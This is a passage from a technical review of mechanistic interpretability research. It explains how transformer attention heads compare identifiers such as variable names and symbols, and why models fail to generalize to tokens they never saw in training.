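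### Isolating one code

To find where a head represents each code, Lee and colleagues compare keys that differ in that code only. Take a query $q$ with the first code $z_1$. They construct one key, $k^+$, with the same first code, and another, $k^-$, with a different first code $z_1'$. Both keys have the same second code, which they draw at random. They average the outer products of queries and keys over many such triplets and subtract one average from the other. The result is the *contrastive covariance*:

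$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^T\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^T\big].$$

Apart from noise and the payload, the two keys differ by $W_K A_1 (z_1 - z_1')$. The query's second code is independent of this difference and averages out, which leaves

$$\Delta C = W_Q B_1\; \mathbb{E}\big[z_1 (z_1 - z_1')^T\big]\; A_1^T W_K^T .$$

For a binary code of length $r_1$, the expectation in the middle is the identity matrix times $2^{r_1}/(2^{r_1} - 1)$ if all wrong codes are equally likely. With three bits, the factor is 8/7. $\Delta C$ therefore has rank $r_1$ if the query and key weights preserve every dimension of the code.

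A singular value decomposition splits $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, and gives each pair a strength. Lee and colleagues count how many pairs account for 99% of the total squared strength. This number matched the true length of each code whenever the head had room for both.

The right rank doesn't show that the head matches the codes, though. Random query and key weights in a 16-dimensional head would also preserve a three-bit code and give a rank of about three. A better indicator is the trace of $\Delta C$, which equals the average amount that a matching code adds to the dot product:

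$$\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C) = \mathbb{E}\big[q \cdot k^+ - q \cdot k^-\big].$$

Random weights give a trace of zero on average. The trace can be large and positive only if the query and key directions line up. Lee and colleagues found this alignment in a 16-dimensional head with codes of three and five bits. When they projected the queries and keys onto the directions for the three-bit code, the code's eight possible values formed the corners of a cube, and queries and keys with the same value landed on the same corner.

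### Exchanging codes between keys

The recovered directions also make a precise intervention possible. Let $V$ hold the key directions for one code, so that $P_V = VV^T$ projects a key onto them. To exchange this code between keys $k_a$ and $k_b$, Lee and colleagues replaced them with

$$\tilde k_a = k_a + P_V(k_b - k_a), \qquad \tilde k_b = k_b + P_V(k_a - k_b),$$

and left everything else in the two keys alone. If $k_a$ was the right key, exchanging one code leaves both keys with half a match. Exchanging both codes should turn $k_b$ into the right key, and in 51,200 test examples it moved all of the attention there.

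The control, which exchanges random subspaces of the same size, becomes less informative as the codes take up more of the head's dimensions. When $r_1 + r_2$ is close to the head dimension, exchanging a random subspace of that size exchanges nearly the whole key. Lee and colleagues saw the control's effect rise accordingly.

### When the codes do not fit

The head can compare every coordinate of both codes separately only if $r_1 + r_2$ is at most the head dimension. With two six-bit codes, the matrix that compares their coordinates, $B^T W_{QK} A$ with $A = [A_1, A_2]$ and $B = [B_1, B_2]$, has 12 rows and columns. An 8-dimensional head limits its rank to 8, so it can't be a nonzero multiple of the identity.

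In such cases the recovered ranks fell below the true ones and the matrix had large entries off the diagonal, so a coordinate of one code in the query affected the score through a coordinate of the other code in the key. This overlap is called *superposition*.

The head can tolerate some overlap because it has to reject only 15 wrong candidates. If it compares the 12 bits only through a projection onto eight dimensions, the right key leads an average wrong key by about 2.8 standard deviations of the wrong keys' scores, compared with 3.5 for a full comparison. Lee and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes this compression possible because it gives most of the attention to the largest score even when the others aren't zero.

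Superposition makes the covariance method less reliable because the directions it finds for one code also pick up the other. The method also finds only what the researcher knows how to vary. Lee and colleagues defined each code as a unit, but the heads compared individual coordinates, even when they had enough dimensions to avoid superposition. This limitation matters more in pretrained language models, where nobody chose the codes, and Lee and colleagues applied the method to those as well.

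### Which matrix a match requires

A head that solves this task can't simply have the identity component as its query-key matrix, because equal codes look different in the query and the key. It has to undo both embeddings. One matrix that does so is

$$W_{QK} = c\,(B^+)^T A^+ ,$$

where $A^+$ and $B^+$ are pseudo-inverses, so that $A^+A$ and $B^+B$ are identity matrices. If $z$ and $z'$ stack the codes of the query and the key, the score without noise is $c\, z \cdot z'$. When both sides use the same embedding and its columns are perpendicular unit vectors, the formula reduces to $cAA^T$, which is the identity component $cP$. So a match needs codes that line up after the query and key weights have acted on them, and it needs a literal identity matrix only when both sides use the same code to begin with.

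*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) uses a task that fixes the relation between the two codes. Every token is a fresh Gaussian vector, and the query is $e = C e_t + \text{noise}$, where $e_t$ is a randomly chosen earlier token and $C$ is a fixed matrix. The model has to output a transformed version of the token after $e_t$. A suitable score for matching the query to an earlier token $e_j$ is $e^T C e_j$, so $C$ itself can serve as the comparison matrix.

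Models with 2 to 32 layers learned this with a previous-token head and an induction head. Both heads' attention patterns became nearly perfect just as the loss dropped. Gonon and colleagues froze the layers of a trained model and trained only new input and output embeddings on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model adapted quickly, which suggests that the new embeddings mapped the characters to a code the frozen heads could already compare.

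In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) give evidence from a model's weights that, in one case, both sides do use the same code. The model solves problems such as `c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?`, with 12 variable names and addition modulo 59. It has two layers with one 128-dimensional head each, and a feedforward layer after the second head. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the name before it, and the final `=` token attends to the two operands. The same value-output path copies the names in both cases, so the `17` and `=` tokens receive the same rewritten version of `b`.

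Exoo and colleagues calculated the second head's match score for every pair of rewritten names. The scores formed a strong diagonal, meaning each name scored highest with itself. The diagonal went from weak to strong between training steps 5,300 and 5,400, when accuracy on problems with variables also jumped. The detailed analysis covers one training run, but a second run had similar jumps at different times.

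The comparison depended on the first layer's output. Training never included `b` as the second operand, and the model failed on such problems until about step 14,500, mainly because the `=` token attended too little to `b` in the first layer. As a result, too little information about that name reached the second head. Once the first layer's attention to `b` improved, the second head found the right number.

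All 12 names occur in training, so the diagonal could come from a lookup table or from an identity component. Exoo and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model that can already add, the main part of one gradient step is a lookup table, a sum with one term for each variable name.

The compared vectors needn't be close to the original embeddings. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer where the queries, keys and values come mainly from the output of the first feedforward layer. An induction head doesn't need that layer, but the match works the same way if the queries and keys carry compatible codes.

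### A score matrix for color and shape

Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, studied matching in a vocabulary of three colors and three shapes, which is small enough to examine completely. Given a command such as "red cylinder", their model had to choose the right cell of a six-by-six grid. A single layer with one head and no feedforward part reached 100% after training on 90,000 examples, including on commands for red circles, which never appeared in the training data.

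The grid cells act as queries here and the command words as keys. Sikarwar and colleagues computed the match score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Red objects score highly with "red" and cylinders with "cylinder", so a red cylinder has two matches, a red circle has one and a green square has none. The model turns these into a number for each cell $i$:

$$L_i \approx 2 + \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, s_j ,$$

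where $j$ runs over the two command words, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $s_j$ is the amount that word $j$'s value adds. The cell with the largest number wins.

This calculation counts matches, so it needs a smaller margin than a lookup does. Suppose all 36 grid cells score 0 as keys. If a matching word scored 10, cells with one match and cells with two would both give the command almost all their attention, and $L_i$ would be nearly the same for both. If a matching word scores 3.2, a cell with one match gives the command about 40% of its attention and a cell with two gives it about 58%, and a large $s_j$ can turn that difference into a clear preference.

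Sikarwar and colleagues supported the evidence from the weights with a reconstruction. They simplified the learned score matrix by hand while keeping its pattern, and the resulting model also reached 100% on every test. The embeddings represent the word "red" and the color of a red object in separate coordinates, so the head had to learn which coordinates correspond, and the matrix is not a literal identity matrix. In some training runs, the command words had a negative $s_j$ and the score matrix differed to match.

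One head could also handle size in commands such as "small red circle", where "small" depends on the other objects in the grid. But the single layer reached only 31.9% on commands that relate two objects, such as those asking for an object of the same color as another. Two layers reached 99.4%, presumably because the model has to find one object before it can look for the other.

The training data can easily interfere with a match. At first the model did poorly on green squares, which had appeared in training only as distractors. When Sikarwar and colleagues removed about 75% of those distractors, accuracy rose to 100%. The model had learned what "green" and "square" mean, but it had also learned that a green square is never the answer.

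### Chains of variable names

In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Learning Equality and Group Operations), Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) studied chains of assignments such as `a=+1; b=-a; e=+b; d=-f; c=+d; f=+e`. The model has to report the value of every variable. Most experiments used 12 variables, with the clauses in random order. Solving a clause requires a long-range step to find the other mention of a variable and a short-range step to read the sign beside it.

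Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, and ALBERT, a variant that applies the same layer repeatedly. Both learned to resolve full chains of variables when training covered all 12. When the researchers trained the models on the values of only the first six variables in each chain, BERT did only somewhat better than chance on the seventh, while ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth.

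The models that generalized to longer chains had developed heads for both steps. The researchers call these association heads, which attended to identical tokens anywhere in the text, and manipulation heads, which attended to nearby tokens. A BERT model pretrained on ordinary text also generalized to longer chains, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the same kinds of heads. The evidence for the association heads comes from their attention patterns, which show that the heads select identical names but not which part of the query-key matrix makes the comparison.

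The models that failed on longer chains used a shortcut in which they jumped to the end of the chain and worked from both ends. This is possible because the last variable's value is the product of all the signs in the text. The example has two minus signs, so `c` is 1, and a model can calculate this by counting the minus signs, without matching any names. High accuracy on chains of the training length therefore doesn't show that a model follows the chain. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) later reused LEGO to study whether models can use structure that recurs across tasks.

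*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* removes the signs, so a model has to find the right number and copy it. The answer to each program's final query is one to four lookups away. The model has 12 layers, eight heads in each and 37.8 million parameters, and it trained on 450,000 programs. It learned in three phases:

| Phase | Accuracy | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
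| Up to step 800 | about 12% | the answer is a digit |
| Steps 1,200 to 14,000 | about 56% | answer with the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| Steps 34,000 to 105,400 | over 99% | follow the chain of names |

The rule about early lines works so well because the program generator favors long chains, which tend to start near the top.

To trace the chain, the researchers changed the number at its start, ran the changed program, and copied individual vectors or head outputs from that run into the original run. If the model then answered with the new number, the copied part carried it. For programs whose answer isn't on the first two lines, the number moved along the chain of assignments. Head 5 of layer 6 was the most important at the first lookup, and three heads in layers 7 to 9 mattered for the second and third. One of those three took part in both lookups, so the model seems to represent the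 names similarly at different points in the chain. In four-lookup programs, the researchers could not trace the number past the second variable.

The trained model also kept its early rule. When the answer was on line 1, replacing the vector at the final token as early as layer 2 still changed the answer in more than 80% of cases. The chain-following heads overrode the rule only when the rule gave the wrong number.

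The researchers also found 26 directions that predicted the variable name and ten that predicted the number. In a second intervention, they exchanged only the name directions between two programs, which changed the answer as expected in 87.08% of cases. Exchanging the number directions did so in 92.17%. So the model represents names and numbers separately, as a lookup by name requires. These interventions act on the residual stream and on head outputs, so they show what the heads move and which information the answer depends on, but they don't isolate the comparison between a query and a key.

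### A name task without a comparison of names

A trained model can solve a task that depends on which names match without ever comparing the names. In indirect object identification, a model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced this to three name tokens and a marker. After `John Mary Mary` and the marker, the model should answer John, and after `John Mary John` and the marker, it should answer Mary. The task uses six names, which gives 60 such sequences, and the model's residual stream has eight dimensions.

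A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads in the same layer, accuracy was 100%. Adhikari analyzed the heads' outputs and found that one roughly adds the two candidate names, while the other contributes the difference between the right name and the wrong one. The simplest version of this computation needs only positions. One head attends to the first two names and adds them, the other attends to the third and subtracts it:

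$$\text{John} + \text{Mary} - \text{Mary} = \text{John}.$$

A single head can't do this because it would have to add some names and subtract others through the same value-output path.

The subtracting head can't be testing the names for equality. In a one-layer model, the query at the marker is the same for every sequence, so the score of the first John can't depend on whether the third name is John or Mary. Adhikari's attention maps may suggest otherwise because, averaged over all name pairs, the head attends more to the candidate that isn't repeated than to the one that is.

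An unrepeated name can get more attention on average than each copy of a repeated name without any test of whether names match. Suppose John attracts three times as much attention as Mary, regardless of position. In `John Mary Mary` the weights are 60%, 20% and 20%, and in `Mary John John` they are 14%, 43% and 43%. On average, the unrepeated name gets 37% and each copy of the repeated name gets 31%. An attention pattern is therefore weak evidence for a match unless the query can carry an identifier.

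In a two-layer model with one head per layer, the second layer's query can carry a name, because the first layer can copy names to the marker. Accuracy fell by about 100% when Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the second layer's queries, about 93% when he subtracted it from the values, and about 27% for the keys. The second layer's queries therefore depend on the first layer's output. Matching names would require this, but the intervention doesn't show that the head compares names. Perfect accuracy also doesn't show that either model learned a general rule, because every training batch contained all 60 sequences.

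### Matching pairs without learning their order

Even a head that matches identifiers may learn less than the task seems to involve. Psychologists use the term transitive inference for concluding that A is greater than C from the facts that A is greater than B and B is greater than C. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether small transformers do this.

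Geerts and colleagues ranked seven handwritten characters in a new random order for each sequence. The context listed all neighboring pairs in both directions, each followed by +1 if the first item ranked higher and −1 if it ranked lower. During training, the final query was always one of these neighboring pairs. At test time, they also asked about pairs further apart.

A two-layer model without feedforward layers learned the neighboring pairs almost perfectly, improving suddenly after about 12,000 steps. Its attention patterns showed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. Each token contained a whole pair, so the model could find the earlier copy of the query pair and return the label that followed it.

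Removing heads supported this account, although the most important head in the second layer hardly attended to the right label. But when Geerts and colleagues kept only that head and one other, accuracy depended closely on how strongly the other head attended to the right label.

The model did no better than chance on distant pairs, unless the pair included the first or last item in the order. Half matches can account for both results. Call the items A to G, from highest to lowest, and suppose the query is BD. The context doesn't contain BD, but four of its pairs have B in the first place or D in the second:

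| Half match | Label |
|---|---|
| B before A | −1 |
| B before C | +1 |
| C before D | +1 |
| E before D | −1 |

If a head gives these pairs equal attention, the labels cancel. AC has only three half matches, labeled +1, +1 and −1, because A has no higher neighbor. These labels sum to the right answer without any reasoning about B. Geerts and colleagues similarly suggest that the model can memorize that an item with one neighbor is always at an end.

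The same kind of model learned to judge distant pairs from the context when training included them, so the architecture doesn't prevent transitive inference. Adding feedforward layers without including those pairs made no difference. Geerts and colleagues also note that the neighboring pairs don't determine the answer for distant ones without a prior assumption that the relation is transitive. The result thus reflects which solution training favors, in this case one that matching alone could supply.

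Matching can find facts that share an item. From "B is greater than C", a head could match on C to reach "C is greater than D", and further layers could continue along the chain. The same lookups also connect "B is next to C" with "C is next to D", even though B isn't next to D. Another part of the model therefore has to supply the rule that allows the conclusion in the first case but not the second. Exoo and colleagues' model divides the work similarly. Its second head finds the two numbers, and the value-output path and feedforward layer then add them correctly for 99.94% of all pairs, whether or not the problem contained variables.

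Two other training methods led to transitive inference. In one, the seven items kept the same order throughout training, so the model could store it in its weights. This model also trained only on neighboring pairs, yet it did better than chance at every distance, and better still for items further apart. The largest component of its final vectors arranged the pairs by the signed distance between their two items.

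In the other, Geerts and colleagues trained the model to infer a linear function from examples in the context, then tested it on the ordering task without further training. It also judged distant pairs correctly more often than chance, and its accuracy rose with distance. Its attention was diffuse and contained no induction circuit. Training on linear regression makes a model more likely to give each item a single number, or rank, which automatically makes the relation transitive.

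Pretrained language models seem to benefit from the same representation, although the evidence here is behavioral. When the stated order contradicted ordinary knowledge, such as by ranking a goldfish above a whale in size, six of the seven models tested did better when told to picture the items on a number line than on a circle.

A dot product can compare ranks as easily as identifiers. If two items have ranks $r$ and $r'$, the dot product of the query $(r, 1)$ and the key $(1, -r')$ is $r - r'$, which is positive when the first item ranks higher. The match-and-copy model could have represented this comparison, but training on neighboring pairs alone did not require it to compute the ranks.

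## Whether the match works on identifiers never seen in training

Symbols not seen in training are the clearest test of whether a match comes from an identity component or a lookup table, because a lookup table has no entries for them.

A model can fail on new symbols for three reasons. Suppose the program is `Q="dog"; R="cat"; print(Q)`, and neither the names nor the values appeared in training. The head may have learned to match only known tokens, so the last `Q` matches nothing. Training may have left the vectors for `Q` and `R` so similar that even a general equality test confuses them. Or the head may find "dog", but the model can't output it because it was never an answer in training.

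### More names or one more parameter

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested the match largely in isolation. They trained a two-layer transformer to read programs such as `a=1; b=-1; print(a)` and predict the number 1 or −1. The training set had $n$ programs with names from an alphabet of $n$ tokens, and the test set had 100 programs with names from a separate alphabet. Because the model predicted only numbers, it never had to write a new name. Training never updated the new names' vectors, so they stayed random and distinct.

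The error on new names fell as $n$ grew, but the model needed a lot of data for such a simple task. The curves don't show whether more programs or more names reduced the error, because both increased together.

More names may help partly because a lookup table with many more tokens than dimensions is nearly an identity component. The embeddings had 128 dimensions, so with a table for 1,024 random unit vectors, a known token would score about $9c$ against itself and a new token about $8c$, where $c$ is the size of each entry. This would also explain why, with 1,024 names, models with smaller embeddings generally did better on new names.

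When the learning rate was too high or too low, models could fit the training programs almost perfectly and still do badly on new names. Templates that contained some fixed tokens were easier than templates made only of wildcards, presumably because a model can recognize the template from a fixed token without comparing names.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues then added one trainable number $a$ to each head, which replaces $W_{QK}$ with $W_{QK} + aI$. The match score becomes

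$$x^T (W_{QK} + aI)\, y = x^T W_{QK}\, y + a\, x \cdot y .$$

If a new token's unit vector is perpendicular to all the known ones, the learned term for two copies of it may be zero, but the added term is $a$. Every match in the training data adjusts $a$, so the value learned from known names also applies to new ones. The added term also compares all 128 dimensions, which the 64-dimensional heads in this experiment could not do on their own. On several template tasks, adding the term cut the data needed by about a factor of ten.

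The $aI$ term compares whole residual streams, including position and anything earlier layers have written. It also compares each subspace only with itself, so it doesn't compare the current token on the query side with the previous token on the key side, which an induction head has to do.

Pretraining can apparently provide some of the same advantage. A pretrained GPT-2 learned one template task better than a randomly initialized copy, and some of its heads already had query-key matrices with strong diagonals.

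### Outputting a new token

Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied the output problem separately, using a task in which the model has to repeat a single input token. With only one token to attend to, the attention weight is always 1, so matching plays no part. Transformers still failed on new tokens, and they did worse as the embedding dimension increased. As with the query-key matrix, early training builds the value-output path mostly from outer products of known tokens' vectors, which have little effect on a new token's vector.

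The remedy again adds a multiple of the identity, this time to the value-output path. The head's output becomes

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,(W_O W_V + bI)\, y_j ,$$

where $b$ is another trainable number. If the head attends to "dog", it now adds $b$ times the vector for "dog" to the final position. Many language models use the same vector for a token at the input and the output. Such a model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream, so the added vector makes "dog" more likely. An ordinary residual connection can't do this because it carries forward the current token's vector and not the attended token's.

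Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, with $b$ added, early training improves copying of new tokens even when the embedding is very wide. The proof covers only the start of training in a network with one attention layer. In experiments, adding $b$ also helped a four-layer transformer learn the version of `print(a)` where the answer is a symbol.

They also tried both changes on ordinary text by training GPT-2 from scratch on two collections of Wikipedia articles. The two numbers per head added 288 parameters to a model with 117 million. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

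| Dataset | GPT-2 | With $aI$ and $bI$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext2 | 64.00 | 60.46 |
| Wikitext103 | 16.83 | 16.40 |

Perplexity fell by 5.5% on the smaller dataset and 2.6% on the larger one. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, and most tokens in the test text are familiar, so the improvement is little evidence of how the model handles new symbols. The changes add only 288 parameters, but each layer also has to compute dot products of full 768-dimensional vectors, which takes about as much work as scoring all 12 of its ordinary heads.

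### Why unused tokens end up alike

Neither change helps if the new tokens have nearly the same vector. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary training tends to make their vectors this similar.

Let $u_k$ be the output vector of token $k$, and let $\phi$ be the final residual stream after normalization. The model gives token $k$ a probability $p_k$ proportional to the exponential of $\phi \cdot u_k$. If token $k$ is never the right answer, every training example pushes $u_k$ away from $\phi$ in proportion to $p_k$. This pushes the output vectors of all such tokens in roughly the same direction.

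Suppose $i$ and $j$ are both unused. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, one step of gradient descent gives

$$u_i' - u_j' = (1 - \eta\lambda)(u_i - u_j) - \eta\,\big\langle (p_i - p_j)\,\phi \big\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over training examples. Weight decay shrinks the difference between the two vectors. Lazić and colleagues bound the remaining term and prove that the vectors move closer whenever $r^2 p < \lambda$, where $r$ is the maximum length of $\phi$ and $p$ is the highest probability the model gives either token. This is a demanding condition. For 1,024-dimensional features with a typical length of 32 and $\lambda = 0.001$, $p$ has to be below about one in a million.

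However, the condition seems stricter than necessary. If token $i$ has a higher score than token $j$ on some example, then $p_i$ is larger than $p_j$, so the push lowers $i$'s score more. The second term therefore also reduces the difference, as long as the learning rate is small. This fits an experiment in which unused tokens became more similar than used ones even without weight decay, although that experiment used AdamW, which the lemma doesn't cover.

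Weight decay alone would shrink all the vectors without changing the angles between them. The shared push gives them a common direction, while their differences shrink.

When a model uses the same vectors for input and output, this similarity makes a match hard to distinguish from a mismatch. Suppose two new names have vectors of length 1 with a dot product of 0.9. The gap between a match and a mismatch is then 0.1, compared with 1 for perpendicular vectors. To give the right name 99% of the attention among 20 names, the head needs a scale of about 75 instead of 7.5. Training on well-separated names doesn't require the head to learn such a large scale. Adding $aI$ doesn't help, because the dot product barely distinguishes the two names.

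Separate input and output vectors avoid the shared push, but the input vector of an unused token then gets no gradient, so weight decay may shrink it to almost nothing. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, examined 291 repositories of openly available language models. At least one usable token had an input vector with length below $10^{-6}$ in 67 of the 190 repositories with separate vectors, and in none of the 101 with shared vectors. In OLMoE-1B-7B, nearly all the affected vectors had a length of about $3 \times 10^{-12}$.

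The dot product of a near-zero vector with itself is practically zero. Normalization layers don't fix this, because they add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and here that constant dominates the denominator. Liu and colleagues found that a transformer soon restores a normal length at that position by adding information from earlier tokens, but this contextual information presumably can't replace the missing identifier.

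### Separating the failures in logic problems

Lazić and colleagues studied these problems using logic puzzles. Each puzzle used 5 to 20 symbols and listed rules such as "If A then B", some facts and a query. The model had to write out its reasoning, adding one derived fact at a time, and then answer yes or no. Solving a puzzle required matching symbols and copying them.

The models had 10 layers and 60 to 75 million parameters, and each used the same vectors for input and output. The researchers trained them on fresh puzzles with 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 different symbols and held back another 100 for testing. In one test only the query symbol was new, and in another all the symbols were.

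Some models also had *copy attention*, extra heads that add the attended tokens' original embeddings just before the output. This is similar to adding $bI$, but it works better in a deep model, where the residual stream at a late layer may no longer contain a clean copy of the original token. The separate heads also let the model choose where to copy from independently of its other lookups.

The researchers combined each design with four ways of treating the token vectors:

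| Token vectors | Standard model | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | fails with any new symbol | handles one new symbol after training on 9,600, but fails when all are new |
| Frozen at random values | handles new symbols | handles them more accurately or with fewer training symbols |
| Reset every 100 steps | handles new symbols after training on enough of them | handles new symbols |
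| Reset every 100 steps for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | fails once the resets stop | handles new symbols unless trained on only 150 |

The results with one new symbol point to the output problem, because the standard model failed even though a single new vector can't be confused with other new vectors. In its written reasoning, the model often wrote a familiar symbol when a rule led to the new one, and it often left the new symbol out when it was among the facts. Most of its wrong answers were "no" when the correct answer was "yes". Copy attention fixed this, although the models trained on 600 and 2,400 symbols later lost the ability.

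When all symbols were new, copy attention was not enough at any vocabulary size. Lazić and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the vectors being similar, and freezing them restored good performance.

But similar vectors don't fully explain the failure. In the models with temporary resets, the new tokens' vectors became similar again after the resets stopped, with an average cosine of about 0.9. The models with copy attention could still tell them apart, apparently because their heads attended very sharply. Resets may also make the match more general. An entry stored for a particular vector is of little use if that vector changes 100 steps later, while a rule that compares any two vectors still works. Musat and colleagues created the same incentive by giving rare tokens a new embedding in every sequence.

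Lazić and colleagues found that freezing or resetting only the symbols' vectors, while training the vectors of words like "If" normally, worked less well than treating all the vectors the same way. They had expected it to work at least as well, and they don't know why it didn't.

Freezing all vectors is also impractical for a general language model, since the vectors have to store what words mean. In models with 4 to 16 layers trained on web text, freezing them raised the loss considerably. Copy attention lowered the loss slightly.

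### Tests with fresh random vectors

To test new symbols, *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) replaced tokens' vectors with new random ones at test time, so the new tokens could not have become similar during training.

In the main task, a model read a noun and an adjective joined by "is", in either order, then one of the two words again. If the last word was the noun, the model had to write the adjective once and then the noun twice. If the last word was the adjective, it had to write the adjective three times. With made-up words, the model can tell which case applies only by matching the last word to its earlier occurrence.

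Accuracy on random vectors rose early in training and then collapsed, while accuracy on known words stayed high. Similarity between vectors can't explain the collapse, so the models seem to have lost a general way of doing the task. Alternatively, the known words' vectors may have moved away from their random starting distribution, so that a new random vector no longer resembled them.

Models trained on natural text showed a similar rise and fall. When Anand and colleagues filled the blanks in "The ... is ..." with random vectors, a classifier could tell the noun from the adjective using the internal vectors of a BERT model early in training. By the end of training, the classifier did no better than chance. This test requires the model to use sentence structure, not to compare identifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about matching.

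Memorization seems to be part of the reason. In the main task, 10% of the words could be either a noun or an adjective. When no words were ambiguous, the models never learned to use the context. This resembles the result of Musat and colleagues, where memorized associations removed the training pressure to match.

Resetting all the vectors every 1,000 steps gave nearly perfect accuracy on new random vectors but prevented the models from memorizing useful facts about common words. When the vectors were reset only during the first part of training, the models handled new vectors and also memorized those facts. They relied on the memorized facts for common words and on context for rare and new ones.

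Lazić and colleagues found that temporary resets failed in a standard model. This seems to contradict Anand and colleagues' result, probably because the two tests used different vectors. Lazić and colleagues used the held-back tokens' own vectors, which had become similar again after the resets stopped, whereas Anand and colleagues used fresh ones. Temporary resets may therefore leave a model with a general match but without distinct vectors to apply it to.

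A related method works on an already trained model. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors and restoring the original embeddings after each step. The model became much better at simple syllogisms in which a random vector stood for the subject, but it remained poor at them after ordinary fine-tuning.

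### Unused tokens in released models

Google's Gemma 3 models share input and output vectors, and their vocabulary includes 99 tokens reserved for later use. Lazić and colleagues measured the average cosine between pairs of these tokens and between pairs of ordinary ones in the versions tuned to follow instructions:

| Model size | Unused tokens | Used tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4B | 0.33 | 0.03 |
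| 12B | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27B | 0.24 | 0.01 |

If all the vectors have the same length, the gap between two unused tokens in the 1B model is on average about a quarter of the gap between two used ones. In the 27B model the fraction is about three quarters, which should cause little trouble for matching.

The researchers then fine-tuned the 1B model on logic puzzles with 80 symbols. It reached 90% accuracy in about 500 steps when the symbols were adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps when they were unused tokens. Training may have been slower with the unused tokens because their vectors are similar, but the model had also never learned to write those tokens, and it had plenty of practice with letters as variable names. Fine-tuning the model with fresh random vectors for the same tokens would help separate these explanations.

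Random vectors may not be the best starting point either. In *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) replaced the entire embedding table of OLMo 2, an open language model, and trained a new one. They recommend drawing new vectors from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the old ones, and scaling the learning rate to the size of the old vectors. Vectors drawn this way should be about as distinct from one another as ordinary token embeddings, and similar to those the rest of the model was trained on.

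A new name such as `qwert` usually reaches the model as several familiar tokens in an unfamiliar combination. Lazić and colleagues trained models on symbols of up to two, three, four or five letters, with each letter as one token. The models did well on new symbols of the same lengths, but worse on symbols one letter longer. Some models shortened long names to the maximum length they had seen in training. Models trained on longer symbols tended to confuse long names that began with the same letters. Familiar tokens avoid the problem of unused vectors, but the model has to combine them into one identifier before it can compare names.

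### Building the comparison into the architecture

The relational attention of Altabaa and Lafferty builds a comparison into the model. A head passes on a list of comparison results for the tokens it attends to. Each comparison has the form $r(x, y) = (A x) \cdot (B y)$, where $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices. If $A = B$, this is the usual equality test applied to $Ax$ and $Ay$, provided that these vectors have equal length, and the head does not have to learn compatible codes for the two sides.

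However, sharing the matrix doesn't guarantee that the comparison works for new tokens. $A$ could still project onto the span of the known tokens and discard everything else. For perpendicular tokens, this gives the same scores as a lookup table.

Altabaa and Lafferty tested the design on images of simple shapes in a three-by-three grid. The model had to decide, for example, whether the shape in the top row also appears in the bottom row. Two-layer models with relational heads needed fewer training images than standard transformers with similar numbers of parameters. The advantage was largest on the hardest task, deciding whether two rows follow the same pattern, such as ABA. Sharing the matrix made learning faster still. These experiments measured how much data a model needs, not whether it can compare shapes it has never seen.

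The benefit was smaller on less abstract tasks. In image recognition, sharing the matrix made no significant difference. Language models that replaced half of their ordinary heads with relational ones, without sharing the matrix, had lower perplexity after training on 10 billion tokens, but the improvement shrank with size:

| Approximate size | Standard | With relational heads | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
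| 350 million | 16.94 | 16.09 | 5.0% |
| 750 million | 14.65 | 14.31 | 2.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 13.63 | 13.43 | 1.5% |

The relational models also ran more slowly, because they lacked the optimized software available for ordinary attention.

In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) design a transformer whose behavior cannot depend on symbol names. The model processes a separate copy of the input for each symbol. In the copy for `p`, every `p` gets one fixed vector and all other symbols get another, so the input already marks which positions hold `p`. The copies share weights, and the model combines information across them. To score `p` as the next output, it uses the copy for `p`.

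This design avoids all three failures. A new symbol needs no vector of its own, so training has no such vector to specialize or make similar to others, and the model can output the symbol through its copy. Işık and Li prove that renaming the symbols in the input renames them in the output and changes nothing else.

The model was trained to find truth values that satisfy logical formulas with up to five symbols, then tested on formulas with up to ten. It averaged 95.05% across a range of formula lengths and numbers of symbols, much better than standard transformers, including one trained on formulas with up to ten symbols. On a second task, about logical statements over time, all the methods did about equally well, probably because comparing symbols was not the main difficulty.

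Randomly renaming symbols during training provides much of the benefit of Işık and Li's special architecture when data is plentiful, but the architecture helps more when data is scarce. In one experiment, they renamed the symbols in the training data so that the symbols always first appeared in the same order in the answer. A standard transformer then solved only 41.57% of ordinary test formulas. When trained with random renamings, it solved 93.85%, compared with 98.03% for their own model. With a tenth of the original training data, the standard transformer with random renamings solved 57.48% and their model solved 70.43%.

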